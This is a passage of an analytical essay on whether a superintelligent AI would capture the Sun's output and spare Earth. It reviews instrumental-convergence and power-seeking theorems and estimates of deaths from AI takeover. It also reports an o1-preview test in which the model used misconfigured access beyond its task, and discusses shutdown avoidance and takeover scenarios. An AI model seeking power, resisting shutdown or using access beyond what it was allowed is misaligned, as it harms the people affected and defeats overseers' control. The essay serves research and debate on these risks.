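The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence. His list of useful means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For the Sun, the argument depends on how much effort it takes to build collectors. Once a self-replicating industry exists, its owner can add more with almost no effort, so even a slight use for more energy could justify building them. An AI that cared only about one small place could still use distant resources to defend it or to work out how best to arrange it.

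### What the formal model proves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. The model universe is divided into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, which may use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

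They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it borrows resources, returns them all and yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later recover it. Collectors around the Sun would easily qualify. Those in Armstrong and Sandberg's model recover the energy used to build them in under three days, and even Smith's mirrors at Mars do so in less than two years.

The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. For a region that contains a cheap lunch, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

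- If the agent is indifferent to the region and can spare the resources to borrow, at least one of its best plans takes resources from there.
- If those resources would also let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes some.
- The same holds if the agent does care about the region, provided it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. If it is indifferent to a region and enough zeros remain to flip elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of the region's bits. If it cares about the region, it sets many of the bits to 1 and burns the rest.

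Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their proofs are easy and will look trivial to anyone who already found the argument obvious. The proofs rely heavily on the assumptions that holding resources never puts the agent at a disadvantage, that the agent knows what its actions will lead to, that it stands outside the world it acts on, and that it doesn't mind how long the plan takes.

A more important limitation for the Sun is that the general theorems prove only that the agent takes *something* from the region, and a single solar collector would satisfy them. The agent in the toy universe takes everything because it was given an open-ended goal, one that can use nearly every unit of energy it finds.

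The result changes if the agent's goal is satiable. If the agent can already reach its highest possible score, extra resources can't raise its score, and only the weakest theorem still applies. Taking the Sun's light and leaving it alone are then both among the agent's best plans, and the model doesn't predict which it would choose.

### Three goals as the energy grows

Suppose three AIs each score the power they have, E, in a different way. Let E₀ be the usable power, about 1.3 × 10^24 watts, from a swarm that covers 1 percent of the sky.

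- The linear goal scores E as a share of what a full sphere would deliver, so twice the power is worth twice as much.
- The bounded goal scores 1 − e^(−E/E₀), which always rises but never reaches 1.
- The satiable goal scores E/E₀ until it reaches 1, and then stays there.

| Covering fraction | Linear goal | Bounded goal | Satiable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
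| 1 percent | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 99 percent | 0.99 | 1 − 1.0 × 10^-43 | 1 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 − 3.7 × 10^-44 | 1 |

If only the score matters, the AI with the bounded goal prefers a full sphere to one that covers 99 percent, even though it gains only about 6 × 10^-44 by completing the sphere. Putting a ceiling on an AI's utility is therefore not enough to stop it expanding. The bounded goal is still open-ended by the definition used here.

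But the bounded goal makes the AI very easy to deter. Suppose covering each further 1 percent of the sky means losing something else it values. The AI stops at about 14 percent coverage if each loss is a millionth of its maximum score, and at about 28 percent if it is a trillionth. The AI with the linear goal gains 0.01 from every percent, so losses this small don't deter it.

Risk has an even larger effect. Going from 10 percent to a full sphere might carry some chance of losing everything, perhaps because people or other machines would resist. The AI with the linear goal would accept any risk below 90 percent, because success would multiply its score by ten. The AI with the bounded goal would refuse if the risk were greater than about 1 in 22,000. The AI with the satiable goal would refuse any risk because it has nothing to gain.

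Giving less weight to later benefits, which economists call discounting, would stop an AI from building a swarm only if the discount were very steep. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the swarm doubles about every eight months, so energy invested in growth doubles in that time. An AI with the linear goal would keep investing unless it valued energy eight months from now less than half as much as energy today. A deadline is more reliable. An AI told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible by next Friday has an open-ended goal but no time to benefit from a swarm.

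### Is one open-ended part enough?

A trained AI might have a hundred different preferences, most of them easy to satisfy, rather than a single goal. Defenders of the prediction reply that one open-ended preference would be enough, because once the AI had satisfied the others, it could still do a little better on that one by using more energy.

An AI with even a weak open-ended preference for energy would want the Sun's whole output if expansion required no sacrifice and carried no risk. Suppose the AI's satiable preferences are worth 1 in total, and the open-ended one adds a millionth when the AI has the Sun's whole output. Once the satiable preferences are fully met, building a Dyson sphere is the only way left to raise the score. But if building it carries more than about a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything else, the AI does better by not building it, so a preference this weak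 is decisive only if the AI is extremely confident that building it is safe.

The more preferences an AI has, the more likely it is to have at least one that is open-ended, but also at least one that opposes capturing the Sun's whole output. If each of a hundred preferences independently has a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. The same calculation gives a 63 percent chance of at least one dislike of rearranging the solar system, if each preference has a 1 percent chance of being that. What the AI does then depends on how strong the preferences are and how they combine. Some might be rules that the AI won't break for any gain, rather than amounts that can be added up.

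Defenders also argue that companies want to build ambitious systems. If a system solved one easy problem and then did nothing more, running on a small solar panel, its maker would train a more ambitious one. This is a reason to expect systems that work hard, but it doesn't follow that they will want unlimited amounts of anything, because customers pay for specific results, such as a cancer drug, and want them soon.

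### Would an AI with a satiable goal really stop?

Even an AI whose goal has a clear end point might keep seeking resources. An AI that has calculated the first million digits of pi can't be completely certain they are correct. It could use ever more resources to recheck the digits, and then to check its checks, to reduce any remaining doubt.

A rough calculation mostly removes the worry for a goal of this kind. Suppose one independent check takes a 50-watt laptop a minute and divides the remaining chance of error by a thousand. After 100 checks, the chance of error is 10^-300, and the AI has used 300 kilojoules, a bit less than it takes to bring a litre of water to the boil. Some doubt would remain because all the checks might share a hidden flaw, but repeating them with more power wouldn't reduce that doubt.

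An AI that faced no drawbacks or risks might still carry on. But building a Dyson swarm would alarm anyone who might object, and it would require running trillions of machines that could malfunction. An AI that cared only about its million digits would be risking a nearly perfect result for an improvement of 10^-300.

The worry is much stronger when the AI has to keep something safe. If it must keep a million digits available after calculating them, its task has no end date. An asteroid could hit the computer in a thousand years, another AI could switch it off next week, and in the very long run the Sun will become a danger. More energy allows better defences against all of these, so the AI could find uses for a swarm. People could easily set a goal like this without noticing, because they usually want to keep the results they ask for.

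One proposed remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the suggestion to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. They doubt that a satisficer would be safe, because building a powerful second agent to pursue the goal without limit is one sure way to get a good enough result.

This objection shows that a satisficer might build a maximiser, but whether it does depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. If the task is to compute a million digits of pi, running a short program is good enough and takes far fewer steps than designing a new AI. For a very hard task, such as curing every cancer, handing the work to a stronger AI might well be the first acceptable plan it finds. A satisficer therefore needs a further limit on the plans it will consider. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention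 early research on such "limited optimization".

### What would a randomly chosen goal favour?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis that almost any goal leads to resource-seeking. He first distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing, which the thesis conflates. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

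Some people answer that a superintelligence could gather resources with little sacrifice. Gallow replies that a sacrifice is something an agent doesn't want to make, so this answer already assumes something about the AI's desires. His reply applies less to collectors that return the energy used to build them within days, since they produce a net gain in energy. But an AI could still object to the time involved or the loss of Mercury.

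Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He represents her desires by giving each possible way the world could turn out a score for how much she likes it, and treats these scores as random draws. We have no reason to expect her to like any outcome more than another, and learning her score for one doesn't help us predict the rest. Sia is rational, so she takes the action with the highest expected score.

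Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the actions are. The odds are therefore even between building a swarm and not building one. With more than two options, some may be more likely to be favoured than others, but each has at least a 25 percent chance when there are three options and a 12.5 percent chance when there are four.

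He does find three ways in which random desires tilt her choices:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are predictable. (For this result he also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.)
- In many situations she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
- When one choice leads to another, she tends to prefer the path that offers more choices later.

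The preference for keeping later choices open comes closest to supporting the prediction about the Sun. Gallow illustrates it with a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the player takes one. If there are five prizes, the first is Sia's favourite in only one case in five, so she waits in the other four. Collecting energy that can serve many purposes seems much like waiting in this game, because it puts off the decision about how to use the energy.

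An agent can have the chance to choose again without gaining power or safety. Gallow gives the example of an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires will usually prefer roulette, because more possible futures lie beyond it. Building a swarm could also remove options, since taking Mercury apart would rule out every later plan that needs the planet.

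Resources are useful for what an agent does later, so the one-off choices in Gallow's model are the wrong place to look for instrumental convergence. The even odds he finds for a single decision are therefore unsurprising, and his results for a series of decisions matter more.

The other reply is that he counts random desires over complete histories of the world, and most of these aren't recognisable as goals. They rate histories arbitrarily, even on details such as whether Sia pressed the left or the right button on a given morning. An AI that a company trained to get results would probably care about a much narrower set of things, and energy helps with a large share of them.

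I think this second reply succeeds, but it requires giving up the claim that we can predict an AI's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its goals. The prediction now depends on what training does to those goals, and Gallow ends his paper by asking for research on that question. His example of a modest AI wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for a swarm because its goal is urgent and can be fully met. His argument doesn't show that an AI with a linear appetite for power would leave the sunlight uncollected.

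### From some energy to all of it

David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that people who cite power-seeking theorems treat a weak claim as if it were a strong one. Money would help him do many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that an AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree and care about little else.

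He raises five challenges, which apply to a swarm as well as to his main subject, the permanent loss of human control:

- Many theorems prove something weaker than the argument needs, such as that an agent keeps its options open.
- They describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity whose decision-making is too crude to take account of reasons against doing so.
- They assume almost nothing about the designers, although designers will try to choose good goals.
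- Some of the dangers they describe might have simple technical fixes.
- They leave out moral understanding and moral motives.

Thorstad applies this to the universe of bits. In that model, someone outside it decides how much weight the agent gives each region. If the designers gave a large weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources into it. He also suggests making the agent risk-averse, bounding its utility, or having it estimate how likely people are to find an action morally acceptable and give lower scores to actions they would probably reject.

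Some of these fixes are weaker than they look. As the bounded goal above shows, an AI with a ceiling on its utility would still want the whole Sun unless it also faced drawbacks or risks. Risk aversion should help more, though an AI might decide that staying small was the riskiest course. Giving the human region a large weight doesn't make it safe, because in the model the agent fills that region with 1s whether or not the inhabitants want them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point, arguing that human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match whatever the agent was maximising.

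Still, Thorstad is right about where the burden of proof lies. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes two claims behind the worry. One is that AI agents tend by default to want things we would rather they didn't. The other is that developers will find it hard to be sure, before releasing a system, that they have removed all such tendencies. The theorems are about defaults and don't show how hard it is to improve on them.

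His comparison with robbing a bank also works less well for sunlight than for power over people. A bank robbery has victims, but nobody owns or uses the light that leaves the solar system, so an AI with ordinary human scruples might feel free to build a swarm to capture it, as long as it provided for Earth.

### Turner's theorems and trained systems

The most influential theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them to collect as much reward as it can. They measure a state's power by the most reward an agent starting there could collect, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

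For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and later pick one of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in a state the robot can reach only by staying on. So if the robot cares enough about the long run, it should stay on in three-quarters of the cases. With 99 states to choose from after staying on, the figure is 99 percent. The reasoning resembles Gallow's game with the prizes.

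The theorem establishes what is best for an agent under most arrangements of rewards, but it does not show that trained systems will behave this way. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and the theorem describes agents that collect reward perfectly, which trained systems do not. The reward used in training may also differ from what the system ends up pursuing. Thorstad stresses that a system rewarded for something simple can develop complicated inner processes to do well at it.

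Later researchers have tried to close the gap. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), for example, argued that an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it could be shut down. Their model is closer to how real systems arise, but it requires an assumption about which of the consistent goals training tends to produce.

None of these theorems specifies how much energy an agent would seek. A backup battery can be enough to keep an agent from being switched off. An agent would have reason to seek the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, only if more energy kept helping it achieve its goal.

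### Is sunlight the right resource to want?

An AI with an open-ended goal might consider the Sun very wasteful. Every second the Sun turns about 4 million tonnes of mass into light, and most of its hydrogen will never burn during its normal lifetime. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible over billions of years might prefer to take the Sun apart, store the hydrogen and burn it only when needed.

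Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen into helium would release about 9 × 10^44 joules, roughly 15 times what the Sun would radiate over the next five billion years at its present rate. Matter is also useful in itself. Reversible computers might need relatively little power but a great deal of material, and the Sun contains more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass.

The hard part is getting material out of the Sun, because lifting one kilogram from its surface against its gravity takes about 190 billion joules. If the Sun's entire output were used for this with no losses, it would lift about a fifth of Mercury's mass each year, and removing the whole Sun would take tens of millions of years.

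Some people expect an advanced AI to finish taking the Sun apart within 10,000 years. That would require several thousand times the Sun's present power output. Fusing the lifted hydrogen could supply this in principle, because each kilogram fused releases enough energy to lift about 3,300 more. But if even a tenth of the energy became waste heat, the builder would have to get rid of as much heat as about 300 Suns emit. Waste heat also rules out taking Mercury apart in 31 years, and the amount here would be far larger.

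None of this makes a Dyson swarm less likely, because an AI would need enormous power to begin lifting matter, and sunlight is the obvious source. The swarm might then be a temporary step in a larger project. An AI with an open-ended goal could eventually do more than capture the Sun's output.

Another suggestion is that the AI would wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might be dormant, an idea they called the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. Erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, and the universe is getting colder as it expands. A civilisation that saved its energy for the far future might do about 10^30 times as many computations with it.

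Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the calculation rests on a hidden assumption that a computer can get rid of its entropy only by sending it into the background radiation of space. Today's universe is full of matter and radiation far from maximum disorder, which could absorb that entropy instead. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of that capacity at any temperature, so a computer gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

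Their reply seems to refute the factor of 10^30, but it doesn't address the simpler reason for saving fuel, which is that fuel burnt for no purpose can't be used later. Either way, the AI wouldn't leave the Sun to shine as it does now. Even an AI that planned to sleep for a trillion years would have a reason to act first, because it would lose 4 million tonnes of mass every second it left the Sun burning.

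### What present systems show

An AI system can use access that nobody meant it to have. In 2024, OpenAI described a hacking test of its model o1-preview in which the target computer failed to start. A configuration mistake had given the model access to the system running the test. After failing to repair the target, the model used that access to start a new copy of it that would print the answer.

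In one old incident, a system used extra access because it helped with a difficult task. This is weak evidence, but it fits a modest version of instrumental convergence. It is also slight evidence against the hope that developers will easily choose goals that prevent such behaviour.

The incident does not show that the model had an open-ended goal. A hacking test ends once the system has the answer, and an AI whose goal could be fully satisfied would be just as persistent until then.

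The difference would show only after a system had completed its task. Researchers could give a system a task that it can finish beyond reasonable doubt, leave it with time, access and spare computing power, and see whether it kept gathering more resources. If it stopped, that would be imperfect evidence, because it might have seen nothing worth taking, and no current system has had the chance to take something as large as the Sun's output.

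## Would it leave Earth its sunlight?

Many people who are relaxed about superintelligence argue that space holds so much matter and energy that a superintelligence would have no reason to touch the one small planet where people live. This argument is common among supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. It seems plausible because Earth receives so little of the Sun's light.

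### A billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered this claim in 2024 by comparing the Sun's output to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH. Arnault had about $170 billion, and Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of that. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but he won't send it to you just because he is rich.

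The $77 figure is a minimum. A window that followed Earth around the Sun would let through more light, equivalent to about $2.4 million of Arnault's fortune. The argument holds for either amount, because someone who doesn't want what the money would buy has no reason to spend even a cent.

Some readers objected that Arnault has to refuse because billions of people could ask him for the same sum, whereas there is only one Earth. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could also spend a tiny share of its resources on countless other things. Arnault could fund about 2.2 billion projects at $77 each, so even if he chose them at random, any particular project would probably go unfunded.

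Other readers noted that Arnault does give to charity. One put his donations at around $100 million, or about 0.06 percent of his fortune, which is more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. But although his wealth allows him to give, his preferences determine which causes receive the money.

### Why trade might not save the sunlight

People might be able to buy sunlight from the AI. Those who hope for this often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

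| Country | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, but its lead is bigger in buns. It therefore spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and trades them to Sylvania for 15 hot dogs that would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20.

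This calculation compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that both countries keep their land. Suppose instead that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and save three hours of work, even after counting the effort of seizing it. Freedonia would still gain more from trade than from no dealings with Sylvania, but it would gain most from conquest. Yudkowsky points to the European settlers who took land from Native Americans when they could have traded peacefully. He also mentions that horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate.

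For trade to protect Earth's light, people would have to use it to make something that an AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light itself. That would be difficult, because Earth's share of the Sun's output could in theory power about 5 × 10^37 bit operations per second in an ideal computer at Earth's distance from the Sun. People would also have to offer better terms than any other supplier. Arnault might be willing to pay $77 for a cookie if he had no alternative, but he can buy one elsewhere for less.

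Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, goes further in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

### What the argument proves

The reasoning fits into one inequality. Let c be what the AI gives up by sparing Earth's light, v the value it places on Earth keeping that light, and k what it expects to lose by taking it, for example because people resist. Measure all three against the value the AI places on the Sun's whole output. The AI spares Earth if

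v + k > c

Yudkowsky's argument covers the case in which v and k are both zero. The AI then takes the light if leaving it to Earth would mean giving up anything at all. The size of the solar system makes that loss, c, small but not zero. This refutes the claim that an indifferent superintelligence would leave Earth alone because space is big. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would be indifferent. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, saying that he meant to refute one bad argument, and he defends the premise of indifference elsewhere.

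He and Soares do so in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which also discusses why an AI wouldn't leave us alone in such a big universe. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, they make two central claims. One is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, which would leave people with little to trade. The other is that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

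Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain than the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. In another part of the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They think the warning is right even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend. They still think it overwhelmingly likely that a superintelligence built soon would consume Earth for resources.

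### How little concern would be enough?

The most serious critics accept Yudkowsky's logic but dispute his assumption that an AI would not care at all about people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares's post that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Even a very weak preference about what happens to people would outweigh so small a gain.

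Christiano thinks weak preferences of this kind are plausible because minds form their preferences in messy ways. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity would willingly spend far more than that on many things, including the environment and gods that most people don't believe in. An AI might likewise care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Carl Shulman, another researcher who has long written about advanced AI, agreed with nearly all of this.

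A trillionth would not quite cover Earth's sunlight, however. If humanity's resources are $100 trillion a year, the share of the Sun's output that strikes Earth is equivalent to $45,000 a year, and the window that follows Earth is equivalent to $1.4 billion. People already spend more than either amount on protecting nature, so the comparison still supports Christiano, though by a smaller margin than his figure suggests.

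Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. He objected to people who say 99 percent, and also to arguments too weak to establish why it isn't 1 percent.

Ryan Greenblatt reached similar numbers by a more detailed route in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they prefer to or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. This leaves about a 70 percent chance that such a motive would protect people from the AIs' industrial expansion. After adding deaths from the takeover itself, he expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent.

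Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, published the notes with a subtitle that calls extinction unlikely. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25 percent to 35 percent. Nobody has data that could confirm these numbers, so they are best read as a summary of his reasoning.

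### A share of its wealth or a fixed price?

People disagree about how an AI would weigh a "slight" preference against its others. One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that even a billionth of everything an AI might one day reach could be an entire galaxy, which is a great deal to give up for one planet. By the reader's analogy, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples.

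Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI gives up a small share of its resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks people often care in this way. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

The distinction can decide whether Earth keeps its sunlight. Earth receives about 170 million gigawatts. An AI willing to sacrifice only one gigawatt for humanity would take that light. An AI willing to sacrifice a billionth of whatever it controls could spare 380 million gigawatts once it had a full Dyson sphere. That is more than the light that strikes Earth, but far less than the 5 trillion gigawatts that would pass through a window left for Earth in a sphere at Mercury's distance.

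If extra energy brought diminishing returns, an AI would lose much less by leaving Earth its sunlight. For an AI with the bounded goal described earlier, nearly any concern for Earth would outweigh the value of the last percent of the Sun's output.

### Concern for the wrong thing

Soares argues that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as the AI becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

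He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement. An AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on a small preference for preserving humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change people to suit its other preferences.

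Even "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares offer three illustrations, not predictions, of how an AI's concern for people could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous. Or it might copy everyone's minds into a computer and leave them to themselves, until the first person to master the system became permanent dictator.

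Concern for people is also different from concern for Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take much more, but still far less than Earth receives. Greenblatt expects that keeping people in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and that keeping them only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. An AI that cared only slightly about human survival would therefore have reason to move people somewhere compact and let the planet go dark.

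Earth is more likely to keep its sunlight if the AI cares about what people want, since most people would want to keep their planet. Greenblatt considers it fairly natural to care about the wishes of existing beings, because humans do to some extent. His critics reply that he is generalising from one species whose history may have been unusual. Either way, Earth's chance of keeping its sunlight must be lower than humanity's chance of survival, because Greenblatt counts people in shelters and people who agree to live as uploads as survivors.

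A little interest in humans could also turn out worse than none, since it might lead an AI to keep people alive in conditions they would hate, or to alter their minds. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, but he gives about an 8 percent chance that they would lead to many deaths, counting drastic changes to a person's mind as death.

It is hard to see what evidence could settle how much an AI would care about people. Present systems usually behave kindly, which fits the hope that training on human writing produces some concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence of what a system would do once it was smarter and had far more options. The title of Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2025 response to their book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reflects a common frustration that such answers can't be tested. But the hope that slight concern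 would survive in a smarter system is just as hard to test today.

### Would taking the light cost the AI anything?

An AI might spare people it cared nothing about if harming them were more trouble than it was worth. Barnett, who helped found the AI company Mechanize, made this argument in reply to Yudkowsky. He noted that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would lose more than it gained. An AI that attacked people would have to overcome their resistance and the laws that protect them, and other AIs might learn to distrust it. Even small drawbacks would be enough to deter it, because it would gain very little by attacking.

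Yudkowsky's defenders answer that an AI could lose almost nothing in a conflict with humans. With sufficiently advanced technology, it might kill everyone before anybody realised there was a fight. Taking the sunlight is even simpler, because collectors near Mercury would darken Earth without the AI having to attack it, and people would have to attack the collectors to stop them.

People might be able to do serious damage if they attacked the swarm. A dense swarm at Mercury's distance could destroy itself within hours if its steering failed, so a civilisation with rockets and some skill at sabotage would be a real threat. That gives the AI a reason to keep people content, but also a reason to get rid of them first. Soares makes a related point, that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough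 to prevent it.

Shulman, by contrast, argues that assigning several superintelligent guards to watch each living person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If they are right, the danger people pose gives an AI a reason to kill them only while it is still fairly weak, which is also when people have the best chance of stopping it.

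### Strangers, simulations and invisible judges

Some people hope the AI would spare Earth to satisfy someone more powerful than us. The AI might expect to meet alien civilisations that would reward it for keeping humans alive, or that would distrust it if it had killed its creators.

The AI might also wonder whether its surroundings were real. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* suggests to such a system that it may be in a simulation designed to test its benevolence, and that it should always act as if an invisible peer were in control. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls the idea "anthropic capture".

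In one version, which Christiano mentions, people who kept control of their AI would simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and give resources to the ones that treated humans kindly. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. This is a form of acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate without ever being able to communicate, because each predicts what the other would do.

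The price of sparing Earth is so low that even a small doubt could be decisive. Suppose the AI thinks it has a probability p of being in such a test, where sparing Earth would earn it a reward worth r. If its surroundings are real, sparing Earth costs it c. It should spare Earth if

p × r > (1 − p) × c

If the reward is as valuable as the Sun's whole output (r = 1), the AI should leave a window for Earth when it thinks the chance of a test is greater than about 1 in 70,000.

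But many other scenarios also meet so low a threshold. The simulators might reward AIs that wasted nothing. Aliens might prefer humans frozen in their original state to living ones who had changed over millions of years. One of Greenblatt's readers argued that a wager of this kind has to allow for several gods who want different things. The AI would have to work out which behaviour was most likely to bring a reward across all these scenarios, and storing scans of everyone's brains might satisfy more buyers than leaving Earth its sunlight.

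Soares argues in a separate essay that decision theory won't rescue us, though he accepts that an AI might sell stored human minds to aliens. Greenblatt is more hopeful, giving about a 75 percent chance that trade would offer enough incentive to keep humans alive, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. His estimate depends heavily on these conditions, and it doesn't cover whether Earth itself would survive.

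### Earth is also the nearest source of material

The $77 comparison describes an AI that already captures nearly all of the Sun's output. Such an AI would probably have to start from Earth, and at that stage almost everything it could use would be here.

Christiano expects that pollution and other by-products of very rapid industrial growth during this period are more likely to kill people than the loss of sunlight from the Dyson sphere itself. Waste heat alone could be lethal within about a decade if industry on Earth doubled every year.

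Soares adds that living things are also fuel. He estimates from memory that a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times the energy that the same area could collect from sunlight in a day, which is roughly right for land. Burning everything alive on Earth would release around 2 × 10^22 joules, as much energy as humanity now uses in three decades. The Sun emits that much in about 50 millionths of a second, so the AI would be most tempted to burn living things early on, when it had little other energy.

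To protect people during this period, an AI could expand at full speed until it can build shelters, pause to move people into them and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and growing mostly in space would take longer, but he still expects a delay of less than three years and probably less than one. Distant galaxies take billions of years to drift out of reach as the universe expands, so he estimates that a patient AI would lose something like a billionth of the resources it could ever have from a delay of this length.

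An AI with rivals would have more reason to avoid the delay. Pausing for a year would leave its industry half the size of a competitor's if both had been doubling every year, and pausing for a month would leave it about a twentieth of the size if both had been doubling every week. Christiano thinks a struggle between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

### How the price changes as the AI grows

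How much the AI would give up by sparing Earth depends on what it already has and on whether it needs Earth's sunlight or its matter. The table compares several stages. Its figures for matter use Sandberg's estimates of the building material in the solar system.

| Stage | What the AI gives up | Share of what is available at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Industry still on Earth | Use of Earth's surface and materials | Nearly everything |
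| Expansion through the inner solar system | Earth's matter | About half the rocky material |
| Use of all the planets | Earth's matter | About 3.5 percent of the usable material |
| Complete sphere at Mercury's distance | Light through a window | 0.0014 percent of the Sun's output |
| Expansion to other galaxies | About a year of growth | About a billionth, on Greenblatt's estimate |

A swarm of thin collectors doesn't need Earth's matter, because a small part of Mercury would be enough. The middle rows apply to an AI that also wants material for other things, such as computers. Such an AI might want the Sun's matter too. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a coordinated regime would dismantle the star, and that competition would also favour turning more of its matter into machines. If the Sun were dismantled, a window for sunlight would be useless and Earth would need artificial light.

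Most of the table would not matter to a patient AI without rivals. It would compare what it would give up by sparing Earth with everything it expected to have in the end, so being willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people might be enough at every stage. An impatient AI, or one in a race, would care about what it had now, so early on it would spare Earth only if concern for people were among its strongest motives. Whether a slight concern would be enough therefore depends partly on how much of a hurry the AI would be in.

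Resistance is also most useful at the top of the table, while the AI's industry is still on Earth and depends on power stations and factories that people can reach. The AI may still need their cooperation then, too. According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If people could still stop it at that stage, they could demand a window in the swarm, among other things. By the time a fast-growing swarm was measurably dimming the Sun, they might have only a few years left.

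## Could competition produce a swarm without a rogue AI?

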